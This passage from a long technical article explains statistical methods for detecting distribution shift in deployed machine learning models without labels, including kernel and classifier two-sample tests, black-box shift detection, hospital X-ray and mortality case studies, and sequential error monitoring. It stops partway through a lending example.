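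Rabanser and colleagues used the common "median heuristic", which sets the kernel's bandwidth from the median distance between points in the pooled sample. This adapts the kernel to the scale of the data but not to the change engineers hope to detect. Kübler and colleagues note that researchers now often choose the kernel on one part of the data and run the test on the rest. Others test with several kernels and correct for the extra tests.

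High dimension is a harder problem. Suppose each image has 784 independent values with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two images then averages 1,568, with a standard deviation of 79. If one value shifts by a full standard deviation, the squared distance between images from different samples rises by only 1 on average. Noise from the other 783 values hides the change unless the samples are very large. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) show that the power of kernel and distance-based tests falls polynomially with dimension in a fair comparison, where extra dimensions don't also make the two distributions easier to tell apart.

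### Ways to shrink an image

Rabanser and colleagues therefore compared tests on raw pixels with tests on shorter summaries:

- Principal component analysis keeps the 32 directions in which the training images vary most.
- Sparse random projection takes 32 weighted sums of the pixels, with random weights that are mostly zero.
- An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image, here to 32 numbers, and then reconstructs it. They used one trained autoencoder and one with random, untrained weights.
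- A domain classifier is a model trained to tell recent images from reference images.
- The deployed classifier's own outputs can also serve as a summary.

All of these give the same summary to many different images, so each misses some changes entirely. Rabanser and colleagues expect such changes to be rare unless someone designs the images to avoid detection.

### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

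Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the test with a domain classifier in five steps:

1. Mark each reference image 0 and each recent image 1. The marks record only where an image came from, so this step needs no correct answers.
2. Shuffle the images and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the mark.
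4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare the accuracy with chance. If nothing has changed, the number of correct guesses follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in fair coin tosses.

At the 5% level, the accuracy has to exceed about 58% with 100 test images and 52.6% with 1,000. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the approximate power. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε on n test images, the power is

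Φ((ε√n − 1.645/2) / √(1/4 − ε²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that is right 55% of the time gives a power of 26% with 100 test images and 94% with 1,000. Each image used for training is one fewer for testing, so a small window may be too small for both.

The result of this test is easy to interpret. An accuracy of 55% has a plain meaning, unlike an MMD of 0.03, and the images the classifier most confidently marks as recent show what has changed.

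Counting right and wrong guesses discards information, because a score of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99. Kübler and colleagues instead use the difference between the average scores of the two test samples. They prove that the function with the lowest squared error also gives this statistic the greatest power in large samples, so ordinary machine learning software can train it. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (the second collection in *Failing Loudly*), continuous scores outperformed yes-or-no guesses.

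However, every new window requires a newly trained classifier. For this reason, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) leaves out domain classifiers.

### The deployed classifier as a detector

Black-box shift detection runs a two-sample test on the outputs of the classifier already in use, so it needs no new model. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces it with the example of a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. For months the model flags about 0.1% of X-rays, then in January it flags 5%. The model is fixed, so the X-rays must have changed, and an outbreak is the obvious explanation.

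They prove that the outputs reveal a change in the share of each class under three assumptions:

- The shift is a label shift, so images of a given class look the same as before.
- Every class in the new data also occurs in the training data.
- The classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it predicts each class for each true class, is invertible. This means that its pattern of predictions for one class is not a weighted sum of its patterns for the others.

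The argument is short. Write p for the old distribution, q for the new one, y for the true class and ŷ for the predicted class. The prediction depends only on the image. If images of each class look the same as before, then the model also makes each prediction for that class as often as before. The new share of each prediction is therefore

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ | y) q(y)

Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 1% of those without. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, the model flags 1.79% of all patients. If the share flagged rises to 8.9%, then at those rates 10% of patients must now have pneumonia. This works even if the model is inaccurate, as long as engineers know its error rates. The third assumption rules out a model that flags sick and healthy patients equally often, because the share it flags would not change during an outbreak.

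Without the assumptions, an alarm is still evidence of some change in the images, because the distribution of outputs can't change unless the distribution of images does. But a new X-ray machine, rather than an outbreak, could have raised the share of flagged patients, and the equation would then give the wrong prevalence. To check for this, Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the old images so that their classes match the estimated new shares, and then measuring the MMD between the weighted images and the new ones. If a clear difference remains, label shift alone can't explain the change.

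Lipton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST by removing a fraction of the fives from the reference data. When they removed half, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the predictions of a small neural network had more power than a kernel test on the pixels. Training the network further increased the test's power. They attribute the advantage partly to two-sample tests becoming exponentially harder in high dimensions. This overstates the loss of power, which Reddi and colleagues found to be polynomial, but the argument for testing a short output still holds.

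### What the benchmark found

Rabanser and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 contains color photographs of ten kinds of object, with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values per image. The researchers trained their classifiers on 50,000 MNIST images and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, and compared a clean validation set with an altered test set. They ran the tests at the 5% significance level on 10 to 10,000 altered images, with five random splits of the data.

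Most alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images. They were:

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100, on pixels that run from 0 to 255;
- rotation, sideways movement and zoom, from small (10 degrees, 5% and 10%) to large (90 degrees, 40% and 40%);
- adversarial changes, which are tiny adjustments calculated to make a classifier fail;
- "knock-out", the removal of some or all images of one class;
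- two combinations of a medium image change with missing classes.

The next table gives the percentage of shifts detected by each type of summary and test.

| Summary of the image | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 | KS, 10,000 | MMD, 100 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36 | 54 | 72 | 28 | 55 |
| Principal components | 36 | 54 | 63 | 38 | 55 |
| Random projections | 27 | 55 | 68 | 31 | 54 |
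| Untrained autoencoder | 33 | 56 | 77 | 43 | 61 |
| Trained autoencoder | 38 | 55 | 69 | 38 | 59 |
| Deployed classifier's probabilities | 47 | 70 | 79 | 35 | 50 |

"KS" here means a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each number in the summary, with the Bonferroni correction. The best method overall applied KS to the deployed classifier's ten class probabilities. This needs only ten tests, and training has already made the probabilities sensitive to the content of the image.

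A chi-squared test on the counts of predicted classes did much worse, detecting 46% of shifts at 1,000 images. An image whose top probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60 usually keeps its predicted class, so the counts don't change. The domain classifier detected 21% of shifts at 100 images and 51% at 1,000.

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests did about as well as MMD. The shifts they chose may partly explain this result. Noise and rotation change the distributions of individual pixels, and no shift in the benchmark was designed to change only the relations between pixels.

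The averages hide large differences between shifts. These are the percentages detected by the best method of each type:

| Shift | KS on class probabilities, 100 images | KS, 1,000 | KS, 10,000 | MMD on untrained autoencoder, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 3 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Medium noise | 13 | 23 | 37 | 30 |
| Large noise | 63 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Small image change | 30 | 70 | 93 | 63 |
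| Medium image change | 67 | 90 | 100 | 70 |
| Large image change | 70 | 97 | 100 | 87 |
| Adversarial | 43 | 83 | 90 | 40 |
| Knock-out | 7 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Medium image change and knock-out | 93 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Only zeros, with medium image change | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each entry covers about 30 runs, so a difference of ten points between two of them could be chance. The 70% for the best method at 1,000 images is the simple average of the ten shifts, and a benchmark with more faint noise would have produced a lower figure. (The paper's text lists medium noise as both easy and hard to detect. By these numbers it is hard.)

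Knock-out is a pure label shift, which black-box shift detection was designed for, yet it is among the hardest shifts to detect because the samples are often too small. If a class makes up 10% of the images, removing a tenth of it lowers its share to 9.1%, removing half lowers it to 5.3%, and removing all of it lowers it to zero. With ten tests and 1,000 images in each sample, the share has to change by more than 7.7 percentage points, so the tests can detect only complete removal. With 10,000 images the threshold falls to 2.4 points, and they can also detect the removal of half the class. We would therefore expect them to detect about one-third of the knock-outs with 1,000 images and two-thirds with 10,000, close to the 40% and 70% in the table. The proof by Lipton and colleagues guarantees that the outputs change, but not that a small sample is enough to detect the change.

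Detection also improves as the fraction of altered images grows. With 1,000 images, the best method detected 54% of shifts that affected a tenth of the images and 84% of those that affected all of them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers when only a tenth of the data has changed, but they did not compare their tests with any method that does this. In the NeurIPS meta-review of their paper, *Failing Loudly* (2019), this kind of gap was the main point against acceptance.

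### Deciding whether a shift is malignant

Rabanser and colleagues call a shift malignant if it damages the classifier's predictions and benign if it doesn't. After an alarm, they propose this check:

1. Train a domain classifier and rank the recent images by how confidently it marks them as recent.
2. Have somebody supply the correct labels for the images at the top of the ranking.
3. Measure the deployed model's accuracy on them.
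4. Treat the shift as malignant if this accuracy is below the accuracy on reference data by more than a margin the user chooses.

This is no longer label-free, but it needs few labels. Rabanser and colleagues report that labeling 0.1% to 1% of the sample was enough to approximate accuracy on the new data well, which is 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images.

The estimate is biased because the labeled images are the most unusual ones. If only a tenth of the images have changed, the model may fail on most of the selected images but classify nearly all the others correctly. The check therefore works better as a warning than as a measure of overall accuracy. It may also miss errors on images that look ordinary.

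In one experiment, the check correctly identified a medium image change on MNIST as harmful. In another, Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. The reference sample contained photographs taken at angles from 0 to 175 degrees, and the recent sample contained the rest. The tests detected the difference easily, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

They also found a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, which researchers normally treat as samples from one distribution. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centered. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni cut-off of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Their check classed the shift as harmless. Real but harmless shifts are also a problem for hospital monitors.

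### What later work confirmed and corrected

Pullu and colleagues reran three of the benchmark's methods in 2026: Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on raw pixels, the same tests on random projections, and MMD. Their detection rates differed from the originals by an average of 3.0 to 5.3 percentage points. The largest differences, about 14 points, were for random projections, and the team could not fully explain the one at 1,000 images. They did not rerun the tests on the deployed classifier's probabilities, so their work does not directly support the benchmark's main recommendation.

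Their breakdown by dataset adds to the case for it. At 1,000 images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests detected no adversarial shifts on CIFAR-10, and MMD detected 7%. Adversarial changes barely alter the pixels but are meant to alter the classifier's outputs, which is probably why tests on the class probabilities detected 83% of adversarial shifts in the original experiments, averaged over both datasets.

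Other researchers have looked for better summaries. *Failing Conceptually* (2021) replaces the class probabilities with concepts that people can understand, and reports detection rates similar to or higher than those of black-box shift detection. It also ranks the concepts by how much they changed, which helps an engineer find the cause. To detect covariate shift, *MAGDiff* (2023) runs the same Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on features computed from the network's internal activations.

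False alarms are a more serious problem in production than the benchmark suggests. Pullu and colleagues also ran tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They added a synthetic label column, split the table into 50 blocks, and changed some of the labels in the later blocks. In blocks without injected drift, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests always raised an alarm, and exact MMD did so 98.4% of the time. Some of these alarms may reflect real variation in the data. Pullu and colleagues attribute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarms to columns of identifiers, which pushed the statistic to its limit because of how the two samples were drawn.

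A faster approximation of MMD replaces the kernel with 200 random features, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of rows. It raised alarms in only 3.2% of the unaltered blocks. Pullu and colleagues set its threshold using blocks from before the injected drift, and some of those blocks were also used to calculate the 3.2% rate. It detected 80.4% of the strongly altered blocks but was unreliable when the injection changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

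These detection rates would not apply to label-free monitoring because the injection changed only the labels, as Solozobov's flips did in the Lending Club data.

Setting thresholds from a system's own history does carry over. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) supports a similar practice with a benchmark on 21 tabular datasets. The tests behaved differently across datasets, so the paper proposes adapting the significance level to each dataset.

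The Bonferroni correction covers the tests within one comparison, but a monitor repeats the comparison every day or every hour, and each repeat is another chance for a false alarm. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, where they monitored the confidence of MNIST classifiers as they received images of a digit missing from their training data. In a simulation with unchanged data, they tested the mean at the 5% level after every new value from the 20th to the 100th. At least one of the 81 tests gave a false alarm in 23% of runs. If each test had used a separate window of data instead of one growing sample, the figure would have been 98%.

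## Hospital models and alarms without harm

In March 2020, COVID-19 changed what hospitals saw on chest X-rays. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used this natural experiment to study label-free monitoring in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, with 239,235 X-rays from 78,542 patients at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. Their monitor detected the change, but the usual measure of the classifier's performance hardly changed. A hospital then has to decide how to respond to an alarm when nothing seems to have gone wrong.

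### COVID-19 and a stable AUROC

The classifier was a neural network that scored each X-ray for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. Kore and colleagues measured its performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), averaged over the findings. For a single finding, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means a perfect ranking.

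They built three monitors. Each applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a permutation test to a different summary of the images:

- an autoencoder's compression of each image into 512 numbers;
- the classifier's 14 output probabilities, as in black-box shift detection;
- both lists joined together.

To look for the effect of COVID-19, the researchers repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods. Fewer patients came in early in the pandemic, so the researchers lengthened any period with fewer than 500 images. The combined monitor detected, with a delay, both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave. The average AUROC stayed roughly level throughout.

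Kore and colleagues did not correct their p-values for repeated testing, which makes false alarms more likely. But chance is an unlikely explanation for these alarms, because they matched the course of the epidemic and radiologists could see the change themselves.

The stable AUROC is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. AUROC doesn't depend on how common a finding is. If pneumonia became five times as common but looked the same, its AUROC would not change, although the classifier's probabilities would be too low. Averaging over findings can also hide changes. When Kore and colleagues simulated a different mix of hospital sites, the aggregate scores moved by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings were more sensitive. None of the 14 labels was COVID-19, so the AUROC did not measure how well the classifier handled the new disease. Software extracted the labels from radiologists'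 reports, and it may make different mistakes when the patients change.

### How many images a monitor needs

Kore and colleagues also simulated gradual changes in the patient population. They drew two samples of 4,000 images, kept one as the reference, and replaced between 5% and 50% of the other with images from one group of patients. The combined monitor detected the change at 5% when the new images came from patients aged 18 to 35, but only at 30% when they came from patients over 65.

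These percentages are the fraction of the sample that was replaced, not the change in a group's share. Young adults made up 6% of all patients, so replacing 5% of the sample nearly doubled their share, to about 11%. Patients over 65 made up 62%, and replacing 30% raised their share to about 73%. The monitor was therefore sensitive to a rare group becoming more common. Rarity doesn't fully explain the monitor's sensitivity, because it detected extra inpatients (57% of patients) more easily than extra outpatients (19%). Kore and colleagues could not say why, and they warn that a monitor may protect some groups of patients better than others.

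Sample size made a large difference. With 4,000 images in each sample, the p-value fell below 0.05 when the researchers replaced 40% of the second sample with men. If half of all patients are men, that raises the share of men from 50% to 70%. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even at the largest change they tried. The COVID-19 comparison also used 500 images, so the pandemic must have changed the X-rays much more than a large excess of men would.

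Trillium's dataset averages about 4,000 X-rays per month, so a monitor with the larger sample size would have needed a month of data from this busy three-site hospital group to detect even a drastic change in the sex ratio. A small hospital would need much longer to collect that many X-rays.

### Changes that the last layer ignores

An alarm can be correct about the images and still say nothing about the classifier's predictions. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, separate three properties of a change:

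- It is detectable if a test on some summary of the data finds it.
- It is task-relevant if it alters the outputs that people use.
- It is harmful if it worsens a stated measure of performance.

They demonstrated the gap between detectable and task-relevant changes with linear algebra. Their classifiers turn each X-ray into a list of 1,024 numbers, called its representation. The last layer then computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each finding. The result is a logit, which a fixed function converts to a probability. If h is the representation, W the table of weights and b a list of constants, then the logits are

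z = Wh + b

Suppose a representation had only two numbers and the last layer added them. Then (2, 1) and (5, −2) would both give 3. Raising one number and lowering the other by the same amount, however large, would not change the output. A real last layer has many more such directions. The public classifiers in this study have 18 outputs, but the weights for seven of them are practically zero. With the remaining 11, a representation can move in 1,013 of its 1,024 dimensions without affecting any output.

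Badea and colleagues constructed such changes as follows:

1. Find the direction v in which the representations of the reference images vary most.
2. Remove the part of v that the last layer uses. What remains is v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv, where ⁺ marks a generalized inverse.
3. Add a multiple of this to the representation of every image. The three sizes were 0.25, 0.5 and 1 times the typical distance of a representation from the average.
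4. Compare the altered representations with the originals.

The six tests covered two classifiers at three sizes each. A monitor that applied MMD to the 64 main components of the representation raised an alarm in all six, although the outputs differed only by rounding error. A monitor on five of the logits raised no alarms.

The output monitor's lack of alarms follows from the algebra, so the experiment mainly confirms that the representation monitor reacts to changes that cannot affect the classifier's output. The representation monitor also missed changes confined to directions outside the 64 components, raising no alarm in six attempts.

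A scanner is unlikely to produce a change that has no effect at all on the last layer's output. But Badea and colleagues also altered actual images, and in the median case about 87% of the squared change in the representation lay in directions that don't affect the five logits. The other 13% is far more than the 0.5% expected from a change in a random direction. Ordinary image changes therefore affect predictions, but most of the change that a representation monitor measures has no effect on them.

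### Which signals predicted harm

The images were altered in ten ways, including changes to brightness, blur, noise and rotation, at three severities each. This gave 30 conditions, or 60 cases across two classifiers. Each test compared 200 reference images with 200 altered ones. The representation monitor raised the alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Each monitor raised the alarm in only one or two of 30 windows of unaltered images, so few of the alarms on altered images were due to chance.

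Badea and colleagues tested whether the size of a signal predicted the amount of harm. They fitted a simple regression on nine kinds of change in one classifier, then used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind in the other classifier. Their main measure of harm was the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not). They repeated the analysis with AUROC and with the F1 score at a fixed threshold. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the classifier flags.

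The table gives the average prediction error relative to that of always guessing the average harm. Values below 1 mean that the signal helped.

| Signal | Brier score | AUROC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Average shift in logits | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| MMD on logits | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Average shift in pixels | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
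| Average shift in representation | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD on representation | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

For the Brier score, the average shift in probabilities was the best signal and the representation was no use. For AUROC and F1, the order nearly reversed. Badea and colleagues ran significance tests only for the Brier score, so the AUROC and F1 results are descriptive. In those tests, three output signals did better than the baselines after correction for multiple comparisons: the average shift in probabilities, the average shift in logits, and MMD on probabilities.

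A plausible reason for the reversal is that brighter images may raise every score for a finding by the same amount. This would change the average probability and usually the Brier score, but not the ranking of patients or the AUROC. The best signal also has an advantage when harm is measured by the Brier score, because both are computed from the same probabilities. A hospital therefore has to choose its measure of harm before it chooses a monitor. Doctors who read the probabilities as risks need good calibration, meaning that findings given a probability of 20% are present about 20% of the time. If they use the scores only to decide which X-rays to read first, the ranking matters more. In 22 of the 60 cases, the change improved a standard measure of calibration error.

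Both classifiers missed the minimum average AUROC of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set in advance, reaching only 0.733 and 0.714 on X-rays from a different source than their training data. The researchers kept them, disclosed the decision and narrowed their claims. They then repeated the study with two other networks, which scored 0.765 and 0.772. The representation monitor again detected all six irrelevant changes and the output monitor none, but this time the representation signals helped predict changes in the Brier score, with relative errors of 0.54 and 0.59. The repeat study therefore supports the distinction between detectable and harmful change but casts doubt on the ranking of signals.

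### Retraining after an alarm in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used alarms to trigger retraining. They used records of 143,049 patients admitted to general internal medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model predicts every 24 hours whether a patient will die in the hospital within the next two weeks. It uses 91 inputs, mostly laboratory tests and administrative data. After testing monitors on artificial shifts, they chose one that applies MMD to the model's outputs.

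The monitor detected differences between types of hospital, between age groups and between patients admitted from different places. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. Too long a window can dilute a brief change until the monitor misses it. A comparison of the whole pandemic period with earlier data showed no shift, but 14-day windows revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown.

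Many of these shifts were harmful. After the changes in blood testing, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. For patients aged 65 or older, moving a model from community hospitals to academic ones lowered the AUROC by 0.05. For younger patients, the same move raised the AUROC by 0.07 but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.26. The second measure depends heavily on how many of the patients with high risk scores die. Whether the shift was harmful for younger patients therefore depended on the measure, as in the X-ray study.

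Subasri and colleagues then simulated 18 months of daily monitoring, from March 2019 through August 2020. Of the settings they tried, they got the best results by testing 1,000 hospital stays at a time with a p-value threshold of 0.01 and retraining on the previous 60 days of data. The alarm needs no labels, but retraining requires labels showing which patients died. These labels arrive within two weeks, so the method suits this task much better than it would suit lending.

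Retraining after alarms worked better than leaving the model unchanged or retraining at fixed intervals. The comparison with fixed intervals is more informative because it tests whether the alarms were useful or any fresh data would have helped as much. The size of the gain is unclear. Subasri and colleagues report that the AUROC during the pandemic was 0.44 higher than with the unchanged model. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. The same article puts the unchanged model's AUROC for the main diagnostic groups between 0.75 and 0.87, so the 0.44 may be a misprint. The researchers also appear to have tuned the settings on the same 18 months they used to measure the gain, which would exaggerate it.

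### Alarms as a prompt to collect labels

Kore and colleagues propose that a hospital use an alarm to decide when to pay for labels, not as proof of harm. Radiologists would label a fresh sample only after an alarm, to check whether performance had fallen. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a similar sequence in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*: test for a shift in the data, then test whether performance has dropped by more than a clinically acceptable margin, then collect labels from the patient groups most affected. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for monitoring after deployment.

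A few hundred labels can be enough to detect a drop in accuracy. If a classifier's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85%, a one-sided test at the 5% level on 400 newly labeled cases would detect the drop about 92% of the time.

An alarm can also show that an existing audit no longer samples the right mix of patients. Suppose a hospital checks a model's predictions for 90 men and ten women every month because 90% of its patients are men, and the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The measured error rate is about 9%. If the patient population becomes 90% women, the true rate rises to about 19%, but an audit with the old quotas still gives about 9%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that data monitoring is valuable even where labels are available.

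How much labeling an alarm saves depends on how often it goes off when performance hasn't dropped. Suppose performance drops in 5% of months, and the monitor raises the alarm in 90% of those.

| Alarm rate in harmless months | Months that need labeling | Chance that an alarm means harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 49% |
| 50% | 52% | 9% |
| 95% | 95% | 5% |

In the last row, the hospital might as well label a sample every month. A monitor that reacts to almost any change, like the representation monitor in the Romanian study, could easily fall in that row. The Lending Club alarms that stayed on for seven years would have been equally useless as a prompt to label a sample.

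Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, tested a more selective alarm. Their monitor tracks the share of cases that the classifier predicts with low confidence. When this share moves more than two standard deviations from its normal value, the system requests labels for the next batch, and it retrains only if accuracy has fallen. On four streams of spam, phishing and network-attack data, the system used 88.3% fewer labels than one that checked every prediction, and its average accuracy was within about 1.3 percentage points of that system's. In another experiment, they scrambled the least useful quarter of the input features in six datasets, which barely affected accuracy. Their monitor raised no alarms, while a monitor that tracked all the features raised at least one for every dataset.

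These savings are large partly because they are measured against labeling everything, which few organizations do. A fairer baseline would collect the same number of labels on a regular schedule.

Evidence from another hospital also supports using unselective alarms. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro (2025) grouped the years 2008 to 2019 by how similar a Boston hospital's patient records were. The groups matched those found by comparing how well models predicted deaths across years. The main break came when the hospital switched to a new system of diagnosis codes. With only one large break in 12 yearly batches, the study shows that a data shift can accompany a loss of performance, but not how often it does.

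The more serious objection is that a model can cause harm without triggering an alarm. In one of Sethi and Kantardzic's artificial examples, the error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but the share of cases the classifier was unsure about barely changed because the new cases fell far from its boundary. A monitor on the inputs would have caught that shift, but it could not catch concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. A hospital that collects labels only after alarms will not collect the labels it needs to detect such drift.

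The obvious remedy is the periodic labeled audit that Solozobov recommends. It can use a small random sample, and an alarm can bring the next audit forward. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a US Veterans Health Administration model, calls for regular performance audits. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that a system has cleared on its own. Random samples are slow to reveal a sudden change, but they can reveal a drop in performance even when the inputs haven't changed.

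The people who supply these labels should not see the model's answer first. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked readers at two British hospital trusts to accept or reject the output of commercial X-ray software in ten sessions over three months. Agreement was stable at one site and rose at the other, which the researchers interpret as a sign that readers were coming to rely on the software. They did not measure diagnostic accuracy, so the readers may instead have learned when to trust it. Either way, rising agreement is poor evidence that a model is improving.

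Labels also help a hospital avoid unnecessary retraining. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends retraining only after investigating the cause. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested the effect of skipping this step on artificial data streams. After a harmless shift in the inputs, automatic retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. After a real change in the rule that assigns labels, it raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862. Oda's monitor distinguished the two cases and retrained only in the second, so it used no retraining labels on the harmless shift. However, the monitor needs a steady supply of labels to tell the cases apart, and the comparison does not include those labels.

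## A monitor that estimates the model's errors

*A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu et al., 2022) describes how a team at IBM monitored three sales forecasting models in March 2022. Each model predicted a product's average daily sales at one location over the next seven days, so the actual figure was known a week later. Every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing production data with training data was highly significant, but the forecasts stayed about as accurate as before.

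The reason is the sample size, since even the smallest dataset had about 332,000 combinations of product and location. With two samples of that size, a gap of 0.0033 between the cumulative curves is significant at the 5% level. On March 20 the gap for the model's forecasts was 0.065, about 20 times the threshold, yet Eck and colleagues judged that the distribution had not changed in a way that mattered to the business. In the largest dataset, with 13.5 million combinations, the threshold was 0.0005.

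They had hoped to find a drift statistic that predicts a loss of accuracy. But the data covered only one to three weeks per model and accuracy never fell, so they could not tell whether any statistic did.

Monitoring the model's errors, or an estimate of them, is a more direct approach. The monitor must also account for how often someone checks it.

### The cost of checking every day

IBM's system ran its comparisons daily, and false alarms accumulate with repeated tests, as they did in the simulation by Ackerman and colleagues. If a retailer tests independent daily data at the 5% level and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

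The Bonferroni correction can cover repeated tests, but it has to divide the 5% among an unlimited number of days. One way is to give day i a share proportional to 1/i². The test on day 30 then runs at a level of about 0.00003, and the test on day 365 at about 0.0000002. The total false-alarm rate stays below 5%, but later tests need much stronger evidence.

A sequential test avoids this problem. Anyone may check it after every new observation, and its total false-alarm rate stays bounded. One way to build such a test is to bet against the assumption that nothing has changed. Suppose a model normally declines 10% of applicants, and an engineer starts with $1 of imaginary money. After each decline, the engineer's money doubles. After each approval, it shrinks to 8/9 of its value. If the decline rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is

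0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

The bet is fair, so the engineer can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1/20. An alarm at $20 therefore has a total false-alarm rate of at most 5%, even if the engineer checks after every applicant for years.

If the decline rate is 20% from the start, the logarithm of the money grows by an average of 0.0444 per applicant, which is the KL divergence between the two rates. The engineer reaches $20 after roughly 75 applicants.

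This simple bet is slow to detect a change after a long quiet period, because it loses money while the rate stays normal. If the rate doubled after 1,000 normal applicants, the alarm would typically come about 900 applicants later. Practical methods therefore vary their bets or keep starting new tests. Methods that restart usually guarantee a minimum average time between false alarms, which is weaker than a limit on the probability of ever having one.

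### Monitoring errors with some labels

A confidence sequence is a series of confidence bounds, one for each point in time, that all hold together with a stated probability. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use one to monitor a model's actual errors:

1. They compute an upper confidence bound on the model's average error from old labeled data.
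2. As labels arrive in production, they update a lower bound on the average error since deployment.
3. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance, such as five percentage points.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error rates chosen for the two bounds. This holds for any kind of shift, including concept drift and a distribution that keeps changing, as long as the cases are independent and the measure of error has a maximum.

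One experiment corrupted handwritten digits in several ways and tested for a ten-point rise in the error rate. Only moving the digits sideways was consistently harmful, although people would probably find the shifted digits the easiest to read. A test on the pixels could not have ranked the corruptions by harm.

The method can use labels that arrive late or cover only some of the cases. But if a lender's labels take two years to arrive, the alarm is delayed by two years too, and if only accepted applicants have labels, the guarantee covers only those applicants.

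### Replacing the labels with estimates

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, 2024) adapts this test for use without new labels. The method trains a second model, the error estimator, to predict the size of the first model's error from the inputs. Predicting the error can be easier than predicting the label. For example, if a credit model makes most of its errors on self-employed applicants, the estimator only has to learn to recognize those applicants.

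Error estimators are usually inaccurate, so the method uses them only to separate likely large errors from the rest:

1. Train the estimator on old labeled cases that the main model did not train on.
2. Take another set of old labeled cases and choose two thresholds. A case has a high error if its true error is above the first threshold, and the monitor flags it if its estimated error is above the second. Among the pairs of thresholds for which fewer than 20% of flagged cases are mistakes, choose the pair that catches the most high-error cases.
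3. In production, track the share of all cases since deployment that the monitor has flagged.
4. Subtract the share that it flagged by mistake in the old data, then subtract margins for sampling error. The result is a lower bound on the current share of high-error cases.
5. Raise an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the old share.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 old loans, and its model made a high error on 200 of them. The monitor flags 150 loans, of which 120 have a high error and 30 do not. It therefore catches 60% of the high errors, and 20% of its flags are wrong.

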